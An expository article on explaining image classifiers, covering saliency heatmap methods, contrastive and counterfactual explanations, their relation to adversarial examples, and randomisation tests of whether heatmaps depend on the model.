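# Counterfactual, Contrastive and Salient-Region Explanations of Image Classifiers

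## What an explanation of an image classification is

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as a species of bird or a type of tumour. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with millions of adjustable constants called weights. A training procedure has tuned these weights on pictures that people labelled. No single weight has a particular meaning, and the network returns the label without a reason for it.

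Researchers have tried to explain classifications after they are made, mostly in one of three forms. A heatmap, or saliency map, scores each pixel or region by its importance to the output. A contrastive explanation gives the reason the output was one class rather than another. A counterfactual explanation is a statement or image showing a change to the input that would have changed the output. Any of these can look convincing and still have little to do with the computation that produced the label, which is why much of the research involves checking explanations as well as inventing them.

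### From pixels to a label

In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) ask why a classifier labels a photograph Crested Auklet rather than Red Faced Cormorant, another dark seabird of the North Pacific. The photograph is the query image, Crested Auklet is the predicted class (c), and Red Faced Cormorant is the target class (c').

The network receives the photograph as a table of numbers. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 150,528 numbers. The first layers of the network combine neighbouring values, then combine the results, and so on, until they produce a coarse grid called the feature map, perhaps 14 cells by 14. Each cell corresponds to one patch of the photograph, here 16 pixels square, and holds a vector, or list, of several hundred numbers that depend on the patterns in and around that patch.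 One number might be higher where there are orange curves and another where there is fine feathering, but nobody assigned these patterns to the numbers, and many of the numbers have no description in words.

The remaining layers turn the feature map into one score per class, the logit. Logits can be any size, so a last step, the softmax, converts them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

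where $z_k$ is the logit of class k. Suppose there were only three classes, with logits of 6 for the auklet, 4 for the cormorant and 1 for a gull. The probabilities would be about 88%, 12% and under 1%, and the classifier would return "Crested Auklet".

Many explanation methods also need gradients. The gradient of the auklet logit with respect to one pixel value, such as the red value at the middle of the beak, is the change in the logit divided by the change in that value, for a vanishingly small change with every other number held fixed. If the gradient is 0.001, making the pixel ten steps redder (on the usual scale of 0 to 255) adds roughly 0.01 to the logit. Software can compute the gradients for all 150,528 values in a single backward pass through the network, which takes little compute.

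Gradients are also easy to misread. A gradient describes the effect of a small change, which can differ a lot from how much a region contributed to the score. If the beak is already so clearly an auklet's that making it slightly more orange doesn't raise the score, the gradient there may be close to zero, even though painting over the beak would lower the score sharply.

### Three questions about one bird

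Someone who asks why the photograph came out as "Crested Auklet" could mean at least three things.

Someone who asks why a classifier labelled a bird an auklet might want to know which regions of the image mattered. Goyal and colleagues suggest that a standard heatmap for this bird might highlight the crown, the slender neck and the coloured beak. The person might instead want to know why the label was auklet rather than cormorant. The two birds share many of the highlighted features but differ in the beak. Or the person might ask what would have to be different for the classifier to return "Red Faced Cormorant". The answer is an edit that gives the auklet a beak like the cormorant's.

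If the target class changes from the cormorant to the Parakeet Auklet, which also has a red bill but lacks a crest, the best contrastive answer might well move from the beak to the crown. An ordinary heatmap for "Crested Auklet" would stay the same, because its calculation doesn't involve a rival class.

People confuse these questions. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) finds no consensus on what heatmaps are for, and criticizes the usual tests of them for covering "Why Husky?" but neglecting "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?" People also confuse contrastive and counterfactual explanations. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) distinguishes them when there are many classes, but notes that the distinction is less clear when there are only two. That seems right, because if the only labels are "auklet" and "cormorant", any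 change that removes the first label produces the second.

### Where the second and third questions come from

The contrastive question comes from philosophy. Peter Lipton wrote about contrastive explanation in 1990 and returned to it in *Making a Difference*. He starts from the observation that the same cause can explain an event to one person and not to another. A drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than last year, but if the neighbouring countries had the drought too, it does not explain why the famine is in India rather than in those countries. On Lipton's account, a good contrastive explanation cites a cause of the event that has no counterpart in the comparison case. The auklet's beak meets this condition, but its neck does not because the comparison case has a counterpart to it.

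Lipton adds that the comparison case is often a substitute. People would ideally compare a thing with itself in a world where the event did not happen, but they cannot observe that world, so they look for a similar case in this one. With an image classifier, they can come close to the ideal comparison by editing the photograph and running the network again. Goyal and colleagues combine the two approaches by taking the edit from a real photograph of the other bird.

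Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, brought this work to computer scientists, drawing on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. The review's first finding is that people ask why P happened instead of Q, rather than just why P happened. Following Lipton, Miller calls P the fact and Q the foil. In one example, an imaginary arthropod classifier labels a picture as a spider. To explain why the label is spider rather than beetle, it is enough to say that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six, without mentioning eyes, wings or stingers. A contrastive answer can therefore be complete without being a full account of the decision. However, people often leave the foil unstated, so whoever answers has to guess it.

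Not everyone accepts that explanation is always contrastive. Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber think some why-questions have no hidden foil and come from plain curiosity about how something happened. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubts that all causal explanation is contrastive and thinks older theories could account for it even if it were. This disagreement matters little for image classifiers, because people often have a rival label in mind.

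The counterfactual question reached machine learning largely through law. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) were concerned with people subject to automated decisions. Their main example is an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have received it with £45,000. Telling the applicant this gives them something to contest or aim for, without requiring the lender to reveal how the algorithm works. They argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, contained no binding right to an explanation.

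That changed in February 2025, when the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled on the case of an Austrian customer whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The judgment, reproduced on BAILII, an online library of case law, finds "a genuine right to an explanation" in the GDPR. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), handing over the algorithm is not enough. The release comes very close to the 2017 proposal where it says that it could be appropriate to tell people the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result.

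### The nearest image with another label

Lots of pictures would get the label "Red Faced Cormorant", including every ordinary photograph of one. Most of them explain nothing about the auklet, because everything in the picture has changed at once. So the definition asks for the nearest. Write x for the query image, $\tilde{x}$ for a candidate replacement, $f(\tilde{x})$ for the label the classifier gives it, and $d(x, \tilde{x})$ for some measure of how far apart the two images are. The counterfactual is then the solution of

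$$\min_{\tilde{x}} \; d(x, \tilde{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\tilde{x}) = c' \;\text{ and }\; \tilde{x} \text{ is a realistic image.}$$

*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) gives essentially this formula for a classifier with two classes. It expresses the last condition by requiring $\tilde{x}$ to lie on the "data manifold", the small portion of all possible pixel arrangements that real pictures occupy.

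Wachter and colleagues search for a counterfactual $\tilde{x}$ by keeping the network's weights fixed and adjusting the input $x$. They minimise $\lambda (f(\tilde{x}) - y')^2 + d(x, \tilde{x})$, where $f$ is now a numerical score and $y'$ is the desired score. They raise $\lambda$ step by step until $f(\tilde{x})$ is close enough to $y'$. For $d$, they suggest summing the absolute changes in the features, each divided by how much that feature typically varies. This tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few features.

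Their own trial shows why realism needs a separate condition. They trained a small network to predict law students' grades from earlier marks, an entrance test and race, with race coded as 0 or 1. With a plain squared distance, the search returned race values of 0.3 for one student and −0.4 for another, which solve the equation but which no student could have.

The problem is worse with images, and harder to spot. In the example of the auklet's two-point lead over the cormorant, suppose that changing a typical pixel value by one step of brightness shifts the lead by only 0.0001. Nobody could see a change of one step. But if all 150,528 values change by one step, each in the direction that favours the cormorant, the shifts add up to about 15 points, several times what it takes to flip the label. The result is an adversarial example, an image changed so slightly that people see the same thing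 but the classifier changes its label. Because it is so close to the original, a search for the nearest image labelled "Red Faced Cormorant" will usually stop there, long before it reaches an image with a different beak. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) still describes newer networks as highly susceptible to adversarial examples.

Wachter and colleagues anticipated this, calling the adversarial example a counterfactual "by a different name". They attributed the difference to poor distance measures and to altered images falling just outside the space of real ones. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both answers. They argue that asking for fewer changes does not help, because other researchers have fooled networks by altering a single pixel. They add that adversarial images can exist in the physical world, since people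 have printed them out, photographed them and fooled the classifier again. In their view, the loan example works because "income" means something to the applicant, while a pixel value does not.

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, distinguishes the two by label and distance. A counterfactual must be as close as possible to the original image but may be labelled correctly, whereas an adversarial example must be labelled incorrectly and only has to be close enough to deceive. A computer running the search has no access to the correct label, so a person has to look at the image to judge whether the label is wrong.

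Most recent methods enforce realism by restricting the search to images that a generator (a model trained to make realistic pictures) can produce. This removes the invisible speckle but does not rule out adversarial examples. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) and Bender and colleagues both point out that these exist among realistic images too.

### Faithful and plausible

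An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model in fact relies on. It is plausible to the degree that it looks reasonable to a person. For heatmaps, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, spells out the first idea: the map should mark every region that substantially influences the output, and no others. (Researchers disagree about how to test this, and about whether it asks for enough.)

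You cannot tell whether a map explains a classification just by looking at it. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) includes, as a control, a map made without a classifier, by subtracting a heavily blurred copy of a mammogram from a lightly blurred one. This map marks small spots that stand out from their surroundings, which are the sort of thing a radiologist might check.

*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compares two common heatmap methods on a network that recognises Bangla sign language. Maps from Grad-CAM spread over the whole hand and somewhat past it. Maps from Grad-CAM++ fit tightly around the fingers, where a person would expect the meaning of a sign to be, and most people would probably pick them as the better explanation. When the researchers kept only the region that the tighter maps marked and hid the rest, however,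 the network's confidence fell by 97% on average. Some of that fall may come from the hiding itself, since a picture with most of its area missing is unlike anything the network saw in training, but the network was clearly also using surroundings that the tighter maps left out.

An explanation can look wrong and still be correct. Suppose that nearly all the auklets in the training photographs were floating on water and nearly all the cormorants were standing on cliffs. A network could then get most labels right from the background. Water would be a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. A hospital's marking on a scan is a real-world equivalent. If the network relied on the water, a heatmap highlighting the waves would be correct even though it would look like a malfunction, while a more plausible heatmap highlighting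 the beak would be wrong. Bender and colleagues call networks that rely on shortcuts "Clever Hans" models, after the horse that seemed to do sums but was actually watching its questioner. They would prefer a counterfactual that reveals the network's use of the background, even if the image is ugly, to a beautiful one that hides it.

Even adversarial examples may belong here. Freiesleben describes a proposal by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues that these images exploit patterns that predict the label but that people do not use. If so, the speckle that changes the classification from auklet to cormorant is a fairly faithful record of something the network relies on, and it is useless as an explanation only because people cannot interpret it.

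A faithful explanation can also be partial. Wachter and colleagues warn that if a counterfactual leaves an attribute unchanged, this is not evidence that the attribute had no effect. Replacing the auklet's beak may change the label even if the water also influenced the original classification.

The people who build explanations do not always prioritize faithfulness. Miller observes that if the aim is to win a user's trust, persuading them that the decision was correct could sometimes matter more than conveying its true cause. Someone using a heatmap to decide whether to believe a diagnosis would presumably want to know whether it was meant to persuade them or to show what caused the diagnosis.

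## How heatmaps of important regions are computed

Every heatmap method takes a trained network, an image and a class, and computes one number for each pixel or region. Some methods compute these numbers from gradients, some from the feature map, and others by changing the image and running the network again. Not all methods use the same definition of "important", so two correct computations can produce quite different maps of the same image.

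### Gradients

The simplest heatmap shows the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) begins with a classifier that scores a class by a weighted sum of the pixel values, so the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. For very small changes to a given image, a deep network behaves almost like such a classifier, with the gradients as its weights.

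To make the map, they compute the gradient of the class's logit for every colour value. Each pixel has three of these gradients, and its score is the largest of the three, ignoring signs:

$$M_{ij} = \max_{\text{colour}} \left| \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_{ij,\,\text{colour}}} \right|$$

The heatmap has the same resolution as the photograph. It marks the pixels where a small change would affect the classifier's score most, so it can miss a beak that is so clear that small changes to it barely affect the score.

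Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deals with this by collecting gradients along a route. The user picks a baseline image $x'$ that stands for the absence of any content, usually an all-black picture. The computer fades in the photograph from the baseline, takes the gradient at each stage, averages these gradients, and multiplies each pixel's average by the distance that the pixel has travelled:

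$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the output for the class and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the photograph).

The function $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ shows how a gradient differs from an integrated gradient. The function rises with $x$ until it reaches 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so a gradient map would give $x$ no importance, even though increasing $x$ from a baseline of $x' = 0$ raises the output from 0 to 1. Between 0 and 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. Its average is ½, and multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives an integrated gradient of 1.

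The scores of all the pixels always add up to the change in the output, $F(x) - F(x')$, which is called the completeness property. If the network gives the auklet photograph a probability of 0.88 and the black image a probability of 0, the pixel scores sum to 0.88. Software replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to check that the total matches this change and to add steps if it doesn't.

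They also prove that integrated gradients is the only method of its type that satisfies completeness and a few other reasonable requirements, such as giving equal scores to two inputs that play identical roles. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes, such proofs fix the type of method and the route in advance. They also leave the user to choose the baseline, which can change the scores a great deal. Because the formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, a black pixel scores exactly zero against a black baseline, however much the network relies on it. The crested auklet is a dark bird with a nearly black crest, so the crest would get almost no heat with the usual black baseline. With a white baseline, foam on the waves would get almost no heat.

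*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) reviews studies of brain scans and everyday photographs in which different baselines, such as black images and random noise, led to different heatmaps. In medical images, black is rarely neutral, since it may represent air or a particular kind of tissue. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) therefore proposes baselines built from counterfactual images.

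### Feature maps

Class activation mapping (CAM) works on the feature map. The numbers at one position in every cell's list form a channel, such as one that responds to orange curves. In some networks, very little happens after this grid. The network averages each channel over all the cells, then computes each class's logit as a weighted sum of the averages. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, swap the order of the two sums. Leaving out constants,

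$$z_c = \sum_k w^c_k \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

where $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of channel $k$ in cell $(i,j)$ and $w^c_k$ is the weight of that channel for class $c$. The part in brackets is the heat of one cell. The cells add up to the logit, so for these networks the map is an exact breakdown of the score.

Many networks have more layers after the grid. Zhou and colleagues removed those layers and retrained the networks, which in most cases lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. The maps therefore explained the altered networks rather than the originals.

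Grad-CAM removes the need for surgery. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replace the learned weight of each channel with the average gradient of the logit over that channel's cells:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c_{ij} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

$Z$ is the number of cells, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Selvaraju and colleagues apply it because they want only the evidence in favour of the class, and cells with negative totals probably belong to something else in the picture. Without it, the maps sometimes spread beyond the object. With it, a patch of cliff that counted against "Crested Auklet" looks the same as a patch of sky that had no effect, because both are blank.

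Grad-CAM maps look like soft blobs because they are computed on a coarse grid. If the photograph is 224 by 224 pixels and the grid is 7 by 7, each cell covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels and gets a single number. An auklet's beak and half its face might fit into one such square. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph and smooths the transitions between cells, so the soft outlines carry no information about the network. When Zhou and colleagues used GoogLeNet, a 2014 network, to draw boxes around objects, they attributed the inaccurate boxes to its 7 by 7 grid. In a version that they modified to have a 14 by 14 grid, the error rate for these boxes fell from 49% to 43%.

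Averaging the gradient over the grid causes a less visible problem. Suppose a channel that responds to orange has the value 10 in the beak's cell and also in a cell containing some orange lichen. Raising the value in the beak's cell by one adds 0.49 to the auklet logit, while raising it anywhere else does nothing. Grad-CAM averages 0.49 over 49 cells, gets 0.01, and gives the beak and the lichen 0.1 each. The lichen glows as brightly as the beak although the network's output doesn't depend on it. HiResCAM, a variant from 2020, multiplies each cell by its own gradient instead, which here gives 4.9 for the beak and 0 for the lichen. (In the networks that CAM was made for, the gradient is the same in every cell, so the averaging does no harm.)

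*SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems. It keeps the main spatial pattern of the gradients instead of averaging it away, and it combines maps from several layers, some with finer grids. This takes only 3% longer than Grad-CAM. Combining layers raised the share of maps whose hottest point fell on the object by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects, but by only one point for the largest. Such scores measure how well a map matches the object's position, so a map that faithfully showed a network using the background would score badly.

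### Changing the image and running the network again

Perturbation methods hide parts of the image and measure how the score changes, so they need only the network's output, whereas methods based on gradients and feature maps need access to its internals. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) fits 26 explanation methods into one scheme with three choices: how to remove a region, which output to watch, and how to turn the results into one score per region.

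The last choice alone can change the answer. Suppose the network's output depends only on the beak and the crest. It gives "Crested Auklet" a probability of 0.9 when both are visible, 0.8 with only the beak, 0.7 with only the crest, and 0.1 with neither.

Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time and records how much the classifier's score drops. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used it in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to find which parts of a scene a classifier needed. In the example, covering the beak lowers the score by 0.2 and covering the crest lowers it by 0.1. Both parts look minor because the classifier can rely on either one when the other is covered.

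LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) hides many parts at once. It divides the photograph into superpixels, which are patches of similar colour, and makes perhaps a thousand copies, greying out a random selection of patches in each. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts the network's output from the list of visible patches, and uses each patch's weight as its heat. If the four combinations in the example occur equally often and count equally in the fit, the weight is 0.45 for the beak and 0.35 for the crest. The weighted sum can be a poor approximation if the network responds to combinations of patches.

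SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It adds the regions one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the gain that each region brings. The beak brings 0.7 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, for an average of 0.45. The crest's average is 0.35. Together they make 0.8, exactly the difference between seeing both parts and seeing neither. (LIME and SHAP agree here because there are only two regions, and with more they generally don't.)

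The number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of regions, so practical versions of SHAP use samples or shortcuts. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that, when each pixel is treated separately, even a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network for an image of 100 by 100 pixels.

SHAP and integrated gradients both divide the whole change in the output among the inputs, but they can divide it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zero and inputs of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller input along the whole path from the baseline and so determines the output. The Shapley rule used in SHAP assigns half to each input, because raising either one alone leaves the minimum at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective",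 which seems fair.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, use random masks without fitting a formula. They switch the squares of a 7 by 7 grid on or off with equal probability, enlarge the grid smoothly to the size of the photograph, shift it by a random amount, and darken the photograph wherever the mask is off. A pixel's heat is the average output over the masks that leave it visible:

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_n)\, M_n(\lambda)$$

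where $\lambda$ is the pixel, $M_n$ is one of $N$ masks, $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average mask value and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Masking whole squares instead of single pixels keeps the number of possible masks manageable. It also avoids accidental adversarial examples, which scattered changes to single pixels can produce.

In the example, the beak would score 0.85 and the crest 0.80. A patch of water with no effect would score 0.625, the average over all four combinations. A RISE score is therefore meaningful only relative to the others in the map. Because the masks are random, the maps can be noisy, especially when a picture contains objects of different sizes.

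### What goes in the hole

Most networks accept only a complete grid of pixels, so "removing" a region means replacing its pixels, and nobody has found a neutral replacement.

A flat patch of black or grey removes a region's colour and detail, but *Hide and Seek* (2026) warns that such a patch looks unnatural and can affect the network's output. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background, which a classifier may label "balloon". A black patch also barely changes a region that is already nearly black, such as the auklet's crest, so *Hide and Seek* includes white patches too.

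Blurring avoids the hard edges but leaves information behind. The region's average colour mostly survives, and Covert and colleagues note that blur cannot remove large, smooth things such as mountains. Blurring an orange beak obscures its outline but leaves an orange smudge. If the network identifies auklets by the beak's outline, the beak will look crucial, but if it uses the colour, the beak may look unimportant because blurring barely lowers the score. A black patch could make the beak look crucial in both cases.

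Another option is to fill the removed region with plausible content. KernelSHAP, the usual practical version of SHAP, takes the missing values from other examples in the data and averages the outputs. FIDO-CA (2018) uses a generator to fill the region with content that matches its surroundings. Covert and colleagues argue that the only approach consistent with the rules of probability is to average over everything that could plausibly be in the region, given what is still visible.

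Such a fill changes what the map measures, though. If the beak is removed from a picture of an auklet, a good generator will probably fill in another auklet's beak. The score then hardly changes, so the beak gets little heat even if the network relies on it heavily. The map shows what information a region adds to the rest of the picture, but many readers will want to know what the network used.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested how much information the common fills remove and how far they push the image from anything the network would normally see. They found that fills that removed more information produced stranger images, and that filling holes with a generator did not solve this trade-off. They also gave a network images consisting only of the fill, and for most fills it confidently assigned a class. They propose constructing a fill image for each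 network that brings the values in the network's second-to-last layer to zero. This improves the trade-off but makes the fill depend on the model being examined.

### Searching for regions, and vision transformers

Much of the recent work replaces random masks with a deliberate search. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, divide each image into about 64 regions. The standard greedy search starts from a blank image, tries each region alone, and keeps the one that raises the class's probability most. It then tries each remaining region alongside those already kept, and repeats this until it has ranked them all. Because it adds one region at a time, it can miss two regions that are informative only as a pair.

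Their method, TRACE, looks for good combinations of regions before the ranking starts. It draws random sets of a fixed number of regions, runs the network on each, and makes the regions in the best sets more likely to appear in the next round. The greedy search then continues from the best set. They score a ranking by returning the regions to a blank image in order and averaging the class's probability along the way. TRACE raised this score from 0.843 to 0.868 on one version of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, and from 0.841 to 0.848 on ResNet-101, an older convolutional network. Search methods beat gradient methods by a wide margin on this measure, partly because they look for regions that raise the class's probability, which is very nearly what the score measures.

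The version of CLIP with the larger gain is a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches, often 16 pixels square, and exchanges information among all of them at every layer. By the late layers, the numbers stored for one patch may describe other parts of the image, so it is less safe to assume, as CAM does, that they describe what is at that patch's position. Removing regions from the input does not depend on this assumption. It may even be easier with a transformer, which can process the remaining patches without filling in the removed ones.

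Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, present a method called SEAMS that works on transformers and convolutional networks alike. It gives every pixel a mask value between 0 and 1 and adjusts these values by following gradients. Pixels with a value of 1 stay as they are, and a mixture of a blurred copy and a heavily distorted copy of the same photograph replaces the others. The method minimises

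$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\| g(\tilde{x}) - g(x) \big\|^2 + \lambda \alpha$$

where $g$ is whatever output the user wants to preserve, $\tilde{x}$ is the masked photograph with some random cropping, rotation and colour changes, and $\alpha$ controls how much of the original may stay visible. The mask that remains is a small set of pixels that is enough to keep the output nearly the same, at least with this particular fill. Such a set need not be the only one. In their tests, different networks kept their outputs about equally well on different pixels of the same photograph.

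These methods differ enormously in cost:

| Method | Work for one heatmap | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | One forward and one backward pass | Simonyan and colleagues |
| Grad-CAM | One forward pass and part of a backward pass | Selvaraju and colleagues |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 gradient computations | Sundararajan and colleagues |
| Occlusion (64-pixel window, 8-pixel steps) | 441 forward passes | Calculated from the settings of Petsiuk and colleagues |
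| LIME | 1,000 forward passes | Petsiuk and colleagues |
| RISE | 4,000 to 8,000 forward passes | Petsiuk and colleagues |
| Greedy search | About 4,100 forward passes | Gu and colleagues |
| Greedy search after TRACE | About 3,600 to 3,700 forward passes | Gu and colleagues |
| SEAMS | 2,000 optimisation steps | Trędowicz and colleagues |

Running a classifier a few thousand times is practical for one disputed diagnosis, but not for every image a busy service handles. Grad-CAM needs far fewer runs, which probably helps explain why it is still so common a decade after its invention and why researchers keep refining it. The 2026 study of Bangla sign language, for example, uses it.

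### What a heatmap leaves out

A heatmap has one number for each place, so even a perfectly faithful one shows only where the network's evidence is. If it highlights a bird's beak, the reason could be its colour, its curve, its size or the texture where it meets the feathers. Petsiuk and colleagues describe a photograph of several sheep in which a network also detected a cow. The RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. They suggest that the training data had few black sheep. That is a sensible guess, but it relies on people looking at the picture and noticing the colour, because the map would have been the same if the cause had been the animal's posture.

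Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their method, which does not address how the inputs interact or what logic the network applies to them. In the example with the beak and the crest, SHAP's scores of 0.45 and 0.35 don't show that either part alone is almost sufficient. A network that added 0.45 for the beak and 0.35 for the crest would get the same map.

A heatmap also doesn't show what would change the label. Heat on the beak may mean that hiding the beak lowers the score for "Crested Auklet", but whether the label then becomes cormorant, Parakeet Auklet or something else depends on what is put in the beak's place. Subtracting the cormorant's map from the auklet's compares the two classes, but the result still only marks locations. The raw gradient comes closest to describing a change, because its signs show whether to raise or lower each colour value to favour a class.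 The plain gradient map discards those signs, and changing the image according to them usually produces only an adversarial example.

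## Tests of whether heatmaps depend on the model

A heatmap that could have been made without the network can't explain what the network did. The control map in the mammogram study is an obvious example. Some well-known methods run the network but still produce heatmaps that could almost have been made without it. Researchers test for this problem by damaging the network, damaging the image, or building images for which they know the right answer in advance. Others have proved limits on what certain heatmaps can reveal.

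### Resetting the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some heatmaps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained network. They proposed two tests that an edge detector would fail.

The first test replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers and recomputes the heatmap for the same image. Adebayo and colleagues reset the last layer, then the last two, and continue until no learned weights remain. They also reset one layer at a time while leaving the others unchanged. A network with random weights can't recognize objects, so if its heatmap matches the trained network's, the heatmap gives no information about what the trained network learned.

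The second test changes the training data. Adebayo and colleagues shuffle the labels, so that a picture of a 0 might carry the label 7, and train a network until it predicts the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images. The network can only do this by memorising which label goes with each image, so it does no better than guessing on new images. A method that gives the same map for this network and for one trained on the correct labels is not showing how images relate to their labels.

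Their main measure of similarity is rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They also use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns of light and dark.

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation failed. This method computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero whenever the backward pass goes through a ReLU, which produces crisp, attractive pictures. The pictures stayed the same however many layers of weights Adebayo and colleagues reset. Theoretical work by Nie and colleagues suggests that this happens because guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation picture by a Grad-CAM map to add detail, also failed.

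The result for integrated gradients depends on whether the map includes the signs of the scores. In the map for a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, the bird's shape stayed visible after several blocks of layers had lost their learned weights. But the signs were scrambled, and with signs included, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The bird stays visible because the formula multiplies each average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so shapes in the photograph appear in the map whatever the gradients are. A map of only the size of each score could therefore show a convincing bird even if the network can't recognise anything.

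Newer methods can also fail. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues reset only the final classifying layers of a network that identifies brain tumours, and compared the maps before and after. The rank correlation was 0.27 for HiResCAM, 0.33 for Grad-CAM, 0.68 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.92 for LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that weights each cell separately. It was 1.00 for Eigen-CAM, which summarises the main pattern in the feature map without using any class score, so resetting the layers after the feature map cannot change its maps.

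### Objections to the randomisation test

A map can stay the same after a network's weights are reset even when the explanation method is not at fault. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give the example of a handwritten digit on a black background. The correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, but an untrained network may also respond mostly to the digit, since the picture contains nothing else. The two maps then match, and both are correct. Photographs with one large object in the middle may have a milder form of this problem.

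They therefore designed tasks in which a trained and an untrained network should respond to different things. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label the pair according to the espresso. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for each trained network, and its maps for an untrained network looked clearly different. Guided backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient on these tasks.

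This shows that guided backpropagation maps can depend on the network. For ordinary photographs, however, a trained network and a random one can still produce the same map, so a user cannot tell which network it came from.

The test's result also depends on the type of network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) ran the test on three networks that find and label several objects in one picture, and rated by eye how much the maps changed, using 15 detections per combination. One detector, EfficientDet-D0, got the same high rating with all four heatmap methods, including guided backpropagation. With an older detector, Faster R-CNN, guided backpropagation did much worse than integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation did well on EfficientDet-D0 because that network contains no ReLUs, so the method has nothing to modify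 and becomes the plain gradient.

A more basic problem is that the test favors noisy heatmaps. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proves that two unrelated patterns get a very low SSIM. A program that ignored the network and printed new random dots each time would therefore pass with an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks vary from pixel to pixel much as noise does, which may partly explain why plain gradient maps did so well.

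Binder and colleagues also show that resetting the upper layers has less effect than one might expect. They reset one late layer of ResNet-34, a network with skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer and add it to the layer's output. The logits of the network's 1,000 classes still correlated with the old ones, so a faithful heatmap should hardly have changed either.

Even without skip connections, the lower layers determine which parts of the image produce large values. Suppose the units responding to the bird produce values ten times as large as those from the same number of units responding to water. Binder and colleagues derive a formula by which random weights in the next layer give the water the larger contribution only about 3% of the time. The bird will usually dominate the map both before and after the reset, and this is not a flaw in the heatmap method.

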